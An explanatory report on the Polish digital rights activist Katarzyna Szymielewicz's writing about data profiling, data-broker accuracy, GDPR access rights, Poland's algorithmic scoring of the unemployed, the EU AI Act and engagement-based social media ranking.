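# Katarzyna Szymielewicz's public writing on algorithms, profiling and platform power

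## Szymielewicz's background and the three layers of a digital profile

Katarzyna Szymielewicz is a Polish lawyer and activist who writes about how companies and governments use data to judge, sort and influence people. She studied law at the University of Warsaw and development studies at the School of Oriental and African Studies in London. From 2005 to 2009 she worked on data protection and other regulatory matters at the international law firm Clifford Chance, according to *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, a Privacy Conference 2018 speaker biography. She then co-founded the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation in Warsaw, and became its president.

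Panoptykon has monitored state agencies and corporations that collect large amounts of data since 2009, according to CPDP's *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, another conference biography. The European AI Fund's *Interview with Katarzyna Szymielewicz from Panoptykon* says the foundation also follows law-making in Poland and the EU, goes to court, works with journalists and runs educational projects. Panoptykon publishes and files complaints in its own name, so its positions are not necessarily hers. From 2012 to 2020 Szymielewicz was vice-president of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a coalition of 33 privacy and civil rights groups as of 2018. She is a senior adviser to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL). She sat on the civic advisory board of Poland's digital affairs minister from 2011 to 2016 and joined the government's Digital Affairs Council in January 2024, according to UODO, Poland's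 data protection authority.

Much of her writing concerns profiling, which means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their health, income, reliability or taste. A shop that guesses from your purchases that you are pregnant is profiling you, and so is a lender that estimates from your postcode whether you will repay. Her arguments lean on several EU laws:

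- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applied since May 2018, governs the use of personal data and gives people rights over it, including a right to see it.
- The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems according to their level of risk.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms, the strictest for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition duties for dominant "gatekeeper" companies.
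- The Digital Fairness Act, so far only planned, would be a consumer law on manipulative design and unfair personalisation.

### The 2019 essay

Szymielewicz set out her account of profiling in a 2019 essay for the news site Quartz, *Your digital identity has three layers, and you can only protect one*. She told Mozilla's Internet Health Report the same year that she came up with the layers after hearing "for the hundredth time" that there is no problem if people choose to publish their own data. She replies that the data people choose to publish is a small and the least valuable part of the profile.

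The outermost layer is what a person shares, such as profile information, posts and private messages, likes, search queries and uploaded photos. The second layer is behaviour that companies observe, including real-time location, the hours someone is online, how long they spend reading an article, how fast they type and how their fingers move across the screen. This layer also includes relationships, because two phones that are regularly in the same office or in the same house overnight probably belong to colleagues or a couple. The innermost layer is what machines infer by comparing one person's shared and observed data with everybody else's. Szymielewicz's examples are mostly things people would not volunteer, such as illnesses, addictions, IQ, psychological weaknesses and whether a couple is about to separate.

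Suppose a woman posts photos of her newborn. That is shared data, which she could have kept to herself. Her phone also records that she is scrolling at four in the morning, that she types more slowly than she did last year, and that a second phone, which used to be in the house every night, has been somewhere else for three weeks. An algorithm that has processed millions of similar records may now infer that she needs nappies, that she is depressed and that her relationship is ending, and she has no way of knowing that it has done so. The guess about nappies is probably right, but the one about her relationship could be badly wrong if the second phone belongs to a husband who is working abroad for a month.

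This is why Szymielewicz says people can control only the outermost layer. They can post less, encrypt their messages, block tracking scripts and strip the location from their photos, but they cannot choose what a company concludes about them. The limit of their control is less clear than the essay's title suggests, because blocking trackers and refusing location access also reduce the observed data. Websites visited count as shared data in the essay but as observed data in the Mozilla Foundation's *What does artificial intelligence know about you?*, the text of a 2021 video in which she presents the same model. The video text also contains a better argument for her main point. Companies draw inferences partly from a person's friends and from strangers who resemble them, so someone who shares very little can still end up with a detailed profile.

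She then asks what happens when the inferences are wrong. Banks, insurers, employers and border officials rely on correlations because this is cheaper than talking to people and feels more rational than weighing a messy individual story. A correlation that holds for most people is good enough for the company. Someone whose behaviour doesn't mean what it usually means becomes what she calls an "anomaly". Correcting that person's record would cost money and barely improve the company's average result, so nobody does it, even if the person has lost a loan or a job.

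Her remedy is that companies should stop guessing and ask. They would show people their profiles, put questions to them and respect the answers, and in return they would get better data and more trust. She presents the GDPR as a starting point for this bargain. (Her later proposals for redesigning the web go a good deal further.)

Szymielewicz's remedy of asking people directly seems hard to square with her diagnosis. By her own account, advertisers want inferred data because it covers what people won't tell them. A company looking for weaknesses to exploit gains nothing by asking. Self-reports can also be unreliable. Szymielewicz told the Internet Health Report that users would be the best auditors of their profiles, since they have an economic interest in not being judged on false information. But a loan applicant has the same interest in leaving a flattering error uncorrected. One reader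 commented under the interview that they usually tell websites "a pack of lies" about their age. Asking works best where both sides gain from the truth, as with someone who would rather see adverts for tents than for golf clubs, and much less well for credit or insurance.

Szymielewicz's comparison with China's "social credit score" is wrong. She writes that it ranks every citizen on their professional and personal interactions, online activity and public appearances. No such national score existed in 2019, and specialists had already said so. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University reviewed the policy documents in a 2018 study and found a loose group of initiatives rather than a single integrated system. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School spent years correcting the story of the universal score. China did have government blacklists and some city pilot schemes that awarded points. Some of the penalties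 she mentions are real. People on the courts' blacklist can lose access to high-speed trains and to expensive private schools for their children. But they are put on that list for failing to comply with a court judgment, which doesn't require an algorithm to infer anything from their browsing, so the example tells us little about profiling in her sense.

### How accurate are the profiles?

Szymielewicz gave three different answers, at around the same time, to the question of how accurate profiles are. In the essay, a profile is "less a reflection of you than a caricature". When Mozilla asked her whether profiles are inaccurate, she replied "Who knows?", because nobody outside the companies can see a full one. About a year after the GDPR took effect, she told Maciej Chojnowski, in an interview for a Polish website about AI, that internet companies discover people's thoughts, motives and fears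 "with great accuracy". Each answer could be true of different companies or traits. But it matters whether companies more often misjudge people or correctly infer their private thoughts, because these are different harms.

The most careful test from that period covers data brokers, the companies that buy browsing records and sell advertisers audiences such as "men aged 25 to 54". In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) matched brokers' labels to members of a survey panel whose age, gender and interests were already on file. They examined 19 brokers across their tests. The table compares how often a label was right, on average, with the share of the population that fits it.

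| Label | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Male | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | about 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | about 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | about 18% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |

The brokers' gender labels were about as accurate as a coin toss. They came out slightly below chance, but I wouldn't read much into that, because the chance figures describe the general population and the panel may have had a different mix. The interest labels look far more accurate, but the standard was loose, since anyone who played, followed or wanted to read about any sport counted as interested in sports. The gender errors arose partly because families share devices. The "male" label was right 51.4% of the time in households without children and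 37.2% in households with them. In a separate test, Neumann and colleagues asked six ad-buying platforms to show a charity advert to men aged 25 to 54, using whatever data and software they liked. On average, 59% of the views went to the right group, more than double the chance rate. So a system that uses inaccurate labels can still work reasonably well for the advertiser, which is close to Szymielewicz's point about averages.

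In *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*, Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed people the hidden labels that data brokers had given them. At the time, Facebook let advertisers target users by attributes from brokers such as Acxiom and Experian, but did not let users see those attributes. The researchers bought one advert per attribute, and each advert disclosed the attribute it targeted, so anyone who saw it learned that they had that label. The 183 American participants rated 1,432 labels and called about 40% of them "not at all accurate", and 56% of those about investments. Facebook ended these partnerships in October 2018, but the brokers stayed in business. In The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*, Neumann said that the profiles many brokers sold in 2024 were no better than those measured eight years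 earlier.

Errors can enter a profile before anyone has inferred anything. If a device is linked to the wrong person, everything inferred from the device is attached to that person too. *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (2026) reports an audit of one vendor that links devices to named people in American voter files. The auditors compared the age bracket and gender that 119 device users had given in a survey with those in the linked voter records. Both matched in 21.8% of cases. The sample is small and not random, and matching details would not prove that a link is correct.

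Companies that hold people's data directly do better. In the 2023 study *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, 133 people looked at the interests Google had assigned to them. Of these, 65 called the list moderately or extremely accurate, 50 somewhat accurate, 15 slightly accurate and three not at all accurate. However, Google chose which interests to display, and broad interests are easy to agree with.

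None of this work deals with the intimate guesses that worry Szymielewicz most. The closest is an experiment by Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), reported in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. They built an app that, with the user's permission, sent contacts, calendar entries, current location and up to ten photos to a language model and asked it to speculate about sensitive characteristics. After 465 people had tried the app on their own phones, the researchers concluded that the model could often make accurate and invasive guesses about a user's private life and social circle, even from this small share of a phone's data. They used an open model from 2024 on a small cluster, so a company with current models and a full photo library should do better. The app is a prototype and doesn't show what advertisers actually do, but the results suggest that "caricature"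 describes cookie-era brokers and may not remain accurate.

Szymielewicz says errors persist because companies in the market are indifferent to unusual people. An account from Arielle Garcia, a former privacy chief at an advertising firm, suggests that brokers also profit from practices that produce errors. She told The Record that brokers earn more by putting each person in more categories, and that she had seen the same person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic one. Advertisers who pay for such labels lose money, and a company called Truthset now makes a business of measuring the quality of brokers' data. This gives brokers some reason to improve their average accuracy, but not to correct any one person's record.

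The errors do not fall mainly on unusual people. In tests covering 15 brokers, Sapiezynski (2024) reports that better-off consumers were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. People on low incomes are hardly a statistical anomaly, but profiling them accurately may be less profitable. In *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski checked one broker against North Carolina voters and found that it missed or misdescribed one in two Hispanic voters and one in three white voters.

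### The right to see inferred data

Szymielewicz wrote in Quartz that under the GDPR companies "can no longer hide personal data they generate about their users". She was right about the law as written. Article 15 lets anyone ask a company for a copy of their personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identifiable person. The EU Court of Justice held in 2017, in a case about an exam candidate called Nowak, that personal data under the previous law included opinions and assessments. An algorithm's guess about someone's income is therefore personal data, even if it is wrong. The right to take your data to another service is narrower. EU regulators read it as covering data a person shared and data a company observed, but not data the company inferred. These three categories are almost exactly the ones Szymielewicz uses. The right of access also has limits. It lets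 people see what a company has concluded about them, but the reasoning behind an automated decision falls under a separate right to an explanation, and companies can invoke trade secrets.

Users struggle to obtain this data. Between May and December 2018, Panoptykon sent access requests to Google, leading data brokers and other advertising companies. The Panoptykon Foundation (2019) reported that most refused, saying they could not identify the person asking. The brokers track people by identifiers they don't disclose, so a user cannot supply the identifier needed to prove a file is theirs. Panoptykon had partial success against the news site Interia.pl. In October 2021, the Polish regulator decided that advertising categories inferred from someone's browsing are personal data and that the user should be able to see them. Interia answered that it had nothing to hand over because its advertising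 partners had made the categories, according to EDRi's *Hide and Seek* (2022).

That experience explains why Panoptykon also challenged the companies that write the rules. On 28 January 2019 it filed complaints with the Polish regulator against Google and IAB Europe, the advertising industry's standards body. *Legal battle over online behavioural advertising widening* (Szymielewicz, 2019) is her signed account of the case. When someone opens a page that sells its advertising space by auction, software sends tens or hundreds of companies a "bid request" containing data about the visitor and the subject of the page. The industry's list of subjects included "Incest/Abuse Support", and Google's included "eating disorders" and "left-wing politics". Panoptykon alleged that the auctions share more data than advertising needs, that nobody controls what the recipients do with the data, and that users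 can neither see nor correct it.

IAB Europe replied that it only defines a technical protocol and that its categories describe web pages, not people. Szymielewicz answered that a librarian may label a shelf "substance abuse" but may not apply that label to everyone who walks up to it. Google told Fortune (2019) that it bans advertisers from targeting people by health, race or sexual orientation. This doesn't really answer the complaint, which was about who receives the data as well as which adverts people see.

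In April 2019, the Panoptykon Foundation (2019) announced that the Polish regulator had passed the Google complaint to Ireland, where Google has its European headquarters, and the IAB complaint to Belgium. The Belgian authority ruled against IAB Europe's consent pop-ups in 2022. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into Google's ad exchange in May 2019, after an earlier complaint by Johnny Ryan, then at the browser company Brave, as AdExchanger's *Irish Regulators Begin Investigating Google For GDPR Infringement* reported. Six and a half years later, one of the commissioners was still promising preliminary conclusions for early 2026, according to Newman's *Irish Google adtech probe draft conclusion due in early 2026, official says* (2025). The Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ten final decisions from 2025, none of them on ad auctions, so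 on the public record Panoptykon's complaint against Google remains unresolved.

In September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million in a different case, about location data. That case concerns Szymielewicz's observed layer, and it was also slow. Rijo (2026) points out in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 2,951 days after demanding an urgent answer* that the regulator had demanded an "urgent response" from Google in August 2018.

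A third Irish case is directly about users' access to their data. On the day the GDPR took effect, the researcher Michael Veale asked Facebook for everything it held on him in its internal data warehouse, Hive, partly to learn whether it had inferred anything sensitive. Facebook refused, saying that searching Hive for a single user was computationally unworkable. In October 2025 the regulator proposed to treat this as a blanket refusal and to fine the company, now called Meta, between €360 million and €430 million. In May 2026 the Irish High Court rejected Meta's attempt to stop the process, as PPC Land reported, but the regulator's decision is still a draft that other European regulators can contest. Szymielewicz told Mozilla in 2019 that companies would change once the first complaints led to fines, but she also predicted "a long march", which has so far been more accurate.

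The EU Court of Justice has moved faster on sensitive traits. The GDPR bans the use of data revealing health, sexual orientation, political opinions and similar matters unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court held that the ban also covers data that reveals such a trait indirectly, such as a spouse's name, which can disclose someone's sexual orientation. In 2023 it applied similar reasoning to Meta's tracking of visits to other websites, and added that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. This helps Szymielewicz's argument because a company cannot defend a guess about someone's illness by showing that its guesses are inaccurate.

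In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, whether data counts as personal would depend more on whether the particular company holding it can identify the person, the same point on which brokers had turned Panoptykon away. Companies could also refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. The Court of Justice has already moved partly in that direction, ruling that even a first request can be abusive if its main aim is to build a claim for damages, according to iubenda's *DPO Newsletter*. Rijo (2026) reported in *Ireland fines Google €403m over location data flagged in 2018* that member states' governments were still drafting their version in the Council in September 2026, including a legal basis for training AI on personal data with no right to object. The GDPR's current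 access rules stay in force until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text.

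## Opacity as a human choice, from jobseeker scoring to the EU AI Act

Szymielewicz worked on hidden profiles in Polish job centres before she wrote about the ones advertisers use. From 2014 to 2019, job centres gave every unemployed person a computer questionnaire and sorted them into three categories, which determined the help they could apply for. In 2015 she published *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a report on the scheme, with Jędrzej Niklas and the sociologist Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska. According to Panoptykon (2016), the report drew on statistics from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people. The three asked the government to make its criteria transparent, rewrite those based on stereotypes and let people appeal.

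### How Poland scored its unemployed

The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software already held the answers to eight of them, such as age, sex and education, and a clerk entered the rest during an interview. Each answer earned 0 to 8 points, with more points for people the labour ministry considered less employable. The cut-offs between the categories were 22 and 59 points out of a possible 155, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*.

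A 52-year-old woman who left school early, has been out of work for over two years and lives in a remote village would get 5 points for her age, 8 for her education, 6 for her time out of work, 5 for the village and 1 for being a woman. Those 25 points are enough for the second category before anyone has asked about her attitude to work. She would get another 35 if she then said that she registered mainly for the free health insurance (4), wouldn't have come if she had it from elsewhere (4), thinks the job centre should find her a job (7), hasn't prepared a CV in the past month (4), can't say when she could start (8) and isn't prepared to do anything to improve her chances (8). Her total of 60 would put her in the third category.

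| Category | Help available | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Profile I (up to 22 points) | Mainly job offers, with training or a start-up grant in justified cases | Had to look for work |
| Profile II (23 to 59) | The widest range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs, if there was money | Could lose all entitlements for not co-operating |
| Profile III (60 or more) | Special programmes that job centres rarely ran | No duty to look for work, and health insurance regardless |

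*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that about a third of people ended up in profile III. Those who only wanted the insurance may have been content there, but those who wanted training had lost almost all chance of getting it.

Formally, the clerk made the final decision. According to the ministry's early figures, clerks changed 0.58% of the results, while *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts the share below 4%. A clerk who disagreed had to type a justification, and the software showed a warning that every change was recorded. Clerks also had little time to disagree, since the average interview in December 2014 lasted about five minutes. They had more influence over the answers they entered. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one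 clerk ticked "too much competition" for people without an address.

The ministry kept the scoring secret because it thought people would lie to get a better result. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* gives a useful test for this common argument. Gaming is a real danger only if people can easily change what is being measured, and if doing so doesn't actually improve their position. Nobody can game their age or a disability certificate, but anyone can claim to be available immediately. The ministry's worry was therefore reasonable for some of its questions, but it was a poor reason to hide the whole scheme.

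A news site leaked the questionnaire in 2014. Panoptykon took the ministry to court for the full formula, and in 2016 the court ruled that it was public information. But the scoring sheet did not show that its purpose was to ration a budget. Researchers learned only from internal statistical reports, which the ministry gave them voluntarily, that officials had adjusted the formula so that 60% of people would land in profile II and 20% in each of the others. Officials had not tested whether the score predicted anyone's chances of finding work. In 2015 they quietly changed the target to 15–70–15, which they expected to affect hundreds of thousands of people.

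The scheme ended on narrower grounds than its critics had hoped. Panoptykon persuaded Poland's Human Rights Commissioner to challenge it, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). According to Tarkowski's *Poland*, the Commissioner objected to the lack of redress and to the legal basis for collecting personal data, but did not challenge the automated decision-making itself. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the Constitutional Tribunal struck down the data provision because the minister had put the rules on what data to use in a regulation, when they belonged in a statute. The Tribunal rejected the complaint that people had no separate right of appeal, but alerted parliament to gaps in the procedure.

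The government asked the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, to abolish profiling from 14 June 2019, although it could have moved the rules into a statute instead. It cited the ruling, criticism from the state auditor and a survey of 327 job centres, 44.6% of which said profiling did not help them direct support better.

### "Black-Boxed Politics"

The Polish formula used only simple arithmetic, but it was a black box, a system whose workings outsiders cannot see. In January 2020 Szymielewicz published an essay on such systems, *Black-Boxed Politics*, with the computer scientist Agata Foryciarz and the philosopher Daniel Leufer. The essay separates two causes of opacity (Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz, 2020). Some systems, such as large neural networks, are too complex for a person to follow, while others are opaque because their owners won't let anyone examine them. People often confuse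 the two, and so excuse the owners of simple systems as if their software were too complex to understand.

The essay's main claim is that the public can hold a system to account without following its computations. People need to know what the designers wanted, how they turned that aim into something measurable, what data they used, which errors they accepted and why they decided the result was good enough. A city that wants to give benefits to "those in need" has to define need in numbers, and whoever does this is making policy. The essay calls for designers to record and justify such choices. For complex models, it also calls for disclosure of the model type, the training data, the results of stress tests and some worked examples of individual decisions. It concedes that nobody can scrutinise every design choice in every system, and concentrates on systems that make decisions about people,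 particularly in the public sector.

The essay's example of secrecy by choice is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to build an AI lie detector for border checks. Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, asked for documents including the ethics assessment. The authorities refused, saying the ethics report and the public relations strategy were commercially valuable. Neither they nor the developers had offered a technical reason for the secrecy. In December 2021, the EU's General Court partly annulled the refusal. It distinguished information about the general ethics and legality of such technology from details of the companies' own tools, which could stay confidential. Breyer appealed for more and lost in 2023. The courts accepted part of the essay's complaint, but the public still can't see the details needed to judge this lie detector.

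A firm that has spent years building a credit model doesn't want to hand it to competitors, and Cofone accepts that such concerns are often legitimate in competitive consumer markets. But error rates and outcomes reveal very little about how to copy a model. Cofone describes nH Predict, a tool that the American insurer UnitedHealth used to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predictions. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, though fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Regulators would have seen from those two figures that something was wrong, and UnitedHealth could have published them without disclosing any code.

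### Who counts as needy?

Foryciarz and colleagues illustrate their argument with a fictional data scientist called Jasmine. Her hospital serves over 1,200 patients but has only 50 places on a programme that offers physical therapy, psychotherapy, a nutritionist and a personal co-ordinator. The managers want to choose the neediest patients but disagree about who they are. Jasmine suggests either using the hospital's existing software, which predicts how much each patient will cost next year, or building a custom model. The managers choose the custom model. She then asks the doctors to define "needy", say which errors they can tolerate and decide which data she may use.

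A programme for needy patients might have to choose between a woman of 78 with five chronic illnesses and a daughter who manages her appointments, a diabetic man of 45 who lives alone and keeps missing his, and a student with an eating disorder. A model that predicts cost will probably put the woman first. It may put the man near the bottom, because a hospital spends little on someone who doesn't turn up. If "needy" means having nobody to help, he goes to the top, and data can't settle which definition is right. The programme also starts four months after the selection, so a patient who is very ill today may no longer need the place.

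Jasmine also asks whether the hospital should try to include every patient in need, at the risk of admitting some healthy ones, or avoid admitting healthy patients and miss some sick ones. The hospital would face this trade-off if it could decide how many people to admit. With a fixed number of places it hardly has a choice, because the two errors rise and fall together. Suppose 100 patients are in need and the model picks 30 of them for the 50 places. It has wrongly admitted 20 people and missed 70. If it picks 40 instead, both errors fall by ten. Nearly everything therefore depends on the definition of need.

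The story is based on a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted costs, and Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Removing this gap would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mix of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%.

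The study supports the essay's main point, because the harm came from the choice to predict cost, and a more transparent model that predicted cost would have caused it too. But the manufacturer knew that its software predicted cost, and its customers could have known too. Researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' actual health, so publishing the designers' choices would not have been enough without data on the results.

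### Simple models and rebranded statistics

Foryciarz and colleagues argue that organisations should choose a model people can interpret whenever possible, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's claim that opaque models often perform no better. The evidence for this is good where the data fit in a table. In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies of medical prediction. In the comparisons least prone to bias, machine learning had on average no advantage over logistic regression, a decades-old method that weights each factor and adds them up. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts. That result shows that a secret tool can be no better than a simple one, but it is weaker evidence about complex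 models, because nobody outside the company knew how complex COMPAS was.

The claim fails for images, speech and ordinary language, where neural networks far outperform any model a person could read. Even with tabular data, complex models can have a real advantage when the dataset is large, so a bank that says its opaque model is more accurate may be right, but it should have to show the comparison.

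The essay also describes AI as "just statistical models", many of them old methods under a new name. This was a fair description of much of what governments were buying in 2020, and the Polish score did not even use statistics to predict anything. But the essay goes further and describes advanced statistical models as the only AI anyone could realistically expect. Today's general-purpose models still learn statistical patterns from data, so the description is literally true, but readers can no longer learn much from it about what these systems can do. The same model can write software, summarise a medical file and screen job applicants, and its developers didn't have to design it for each task.

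This weakens one part of the argument. Foryciarz and colleagues say that anyone who wants to know what task a system was given can ask its designers. With a general-purpose model, the developer chooses the training data and the behaviour to reward, and the job centre that buys it writes the instructions. Perhaps neither knows why the model prefers one applicant to another. Asking for an interpretable model also doesn't help much if the task requires reading free text. But someone still decides to use the model on jobseekers, writes down what a good candidate is and chooses whether to measure the errors. Those decisions are as open to scrutiny as they were in 2020, and a job centre that only needs to rank people by a few facts can still use a simple formula.

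### What the AI Act gave them

The essay endorsed a Council of Europe recommendation that public authorities assess the human rights impact of AI systems, publish the assessments and refuse to buy from vendors whose secrecy clauses prevent this. Panoptykon made similar demands during the negotiations on the AI Act. In November 2021 it joined more than a hundred organisations, led by EDRi, in calling for impact assessments by everyone who uses high-risk AI, a public register of those uses, a right to an explanation and a way for people to complain.

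The 2024 text includes much of this, but with gaps. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must cover who could be harmed, how humans will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. A private employer that uses AI to filter job applications doesn't have to do an assessment. Organisations send the results to a regulator, and public authorities also enter a summary in an EU database, but nobody has to publish the full assessment. Police, migration and border authorities register their systems in a section closed to the public. Lie detectors for border checks, the technology behind iBorderCtrl, are legal and classed as high-risk, so the secrecy the essay objected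 to could largely continue.

The Act also lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. EU or national law can restrict this right, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. But it covers decisions that a human formally makes, which would have mattered in the Polish job centres.

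However, the Act probably would not cover the Polish score. Its definition of AI covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Officials in Warsaw wrote the score's points and cut-offs themselves. The Act, which responds to the risks of complex systems, would therefore leave out a simple one that limited the options of hundreds of thousands of people. Those people would have to rely on the GDPR.

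The GDPR has turned out to be stronger than it looked in 2020. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach that result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company might comply by telling her how different data would have changed the outcome. Polish bank customers already had a right to an explanation of their creditworthiness, which the Panoptykon Foundation credits to its own initiative.

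Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't settle the question in advance by always putting trade secrets first.

Szymielewicz and her co-authors wanted more than individual explanations, and *Beyond transparency* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Politics*, supports that position. It argues that both technical disclosure and explanations of how different data would have changed a decision leave citizens dependent on experts, and that governments should have to justify the whole system by standards that people have chosen politically. The woman in the Polish example could have learned that a different answer about her CV would have put her in profile II, but she still wouldn't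 have known about the quota.

Most of the AI Act's duties in this area do not yet apply. Those for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit, public benefits and border control were originally due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the EU adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. The new right to an explanation covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027 either.

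One official reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026. Some critics wanted the EU to reduce the requirements as well as delay them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only postponed those demands.

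A company can reasonably object to building and testing a product against standards that don't exist. That objection is much weaker for impact assessments, because a job centre doesn't need a European technical standard to write down whom its software affects, what the software is meant to achieve and how often clerks overrule the result.

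## The case against feeds ranked for engagement

Social media companies use algorithms called recommender systems to score posts for each user and decide what that user sees first. Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which puts at the top whatever the user will probably click, share, comment on or keep watching. Szymielewicz thinks this harms people's mental health and democracy, and by 2026 she had concluded that it "simply has to go".

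### How the ranking works

Cooper and Chapman describe a common design in *Making Recommender Systems Work for People*. The system predicts how likely a user is to take each action on a post, multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. More complex systems use a neural network to produce the score.

In an invented example, a platform gives a weight of 1 to a click, 10 to a share and 0.02 to each second of watching. It has three posts for a user in Warsaw on the morning after Russian drones crossed the border.

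| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a share | Seconds watched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video claiming that Ukraine sent the drones | 20% | 6% | 40 | 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.6 |
| News report on where the drones came from | 25% | 2% | 20 | 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.85 |
| A cousin's holiday photos | 30% | 0% | 15 | 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

The video wins because of its shares and watching time. If the platform counted only clicks, the order would be reversed, so the ranking depends heavily on the weights, which people at the company choose. In the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, whether the reply was friendly or angry. A predicted complaint to the moderators counted heavily against a post.

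### The 2021 essay and the Facebook case studies

Szymielewicz blames these choices on the business model. In "In the Trap of Toxic Business Models", her essay in Pomorski Thinkletter's *Człowiek vs. algorytmy i sztuczna inteligencja* (2021), she argues that Facebook and Google never treated their users as customers. Their money comes from advertisers, so their algorithms have to keep people engaged whatever the consequences. She takes much of this from Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who describes a "race to the bottom" in which the platform that best exploits people's basic instincts earns the most. But she doesn't want to close the platforms or abolish personalisation, because people face too much information and need a filter. She objects that the present filter serves advertisers. Asking users for consent, as the GDPR does, won't change that, because the company still makes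 its money in the same way.

She offers Netflix as a healthier model. Subscribers decide every month whether to keep paying, so in her view Netflix has no interest in keeping them watching for as long as possible. This is too generous. Reed Hastings, then its chief executive, said in 2017 that Netflix was competing with sleep, and the service plays the next episode automatically, a feature that Szymielewicz later wanted social media to drop. Subscriptions probably weaken the incentive to maximise viewing, but people who watch a lot are less likely to cancel.

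Panoptykon looked for this kind of harm in the Facebook feed of one woman, whom it calls Joanna. She was the mother of a toddler, had lost a parent to cancer and was anxious about health. Two of Szymielewicz's colleagues, Anna Obem and Karolina Iwańska, wrote up the first study in EDRi's *Algorithms of trauma* (2021). Panoptykon and the computer scientist Piotr Sapiezynski, who also worked on the data-broker audits, analysed over 2,000 adverts that Joanna saw in two months. About one in five concerned health, and many of those featured terminally ill children or fertility problems. Facebook had assigned her 21 health-related interests, including "oncology" and "genetic disorder". When she switched these off, Facebook inferred new ones, such as "Intensive Care Unit". The number of disturbing adverts fluctuated, and after two months was nearly back to its original level.

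The second study, in June and July 2023, covered posts that Facebook labelled "suggested for you". Panoptykon's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023) reports that Joanna received over 2,500 of them, and that 1,416 (56%) were on subjects she had described as toxic. One was about a 29-year-old whose back pain turned out to be inoperable lung cancer. For a week she clicked "I don't want to see this" on every post about death or illness. She then stopped and waited, but saw no improvement. Sapiezynski attributed this to her history, which still resembled that of people who engage with such posts. Szymielewicz commented that the law doesn't require platforms to offer these buttons, but that if they do, the buttons should work.

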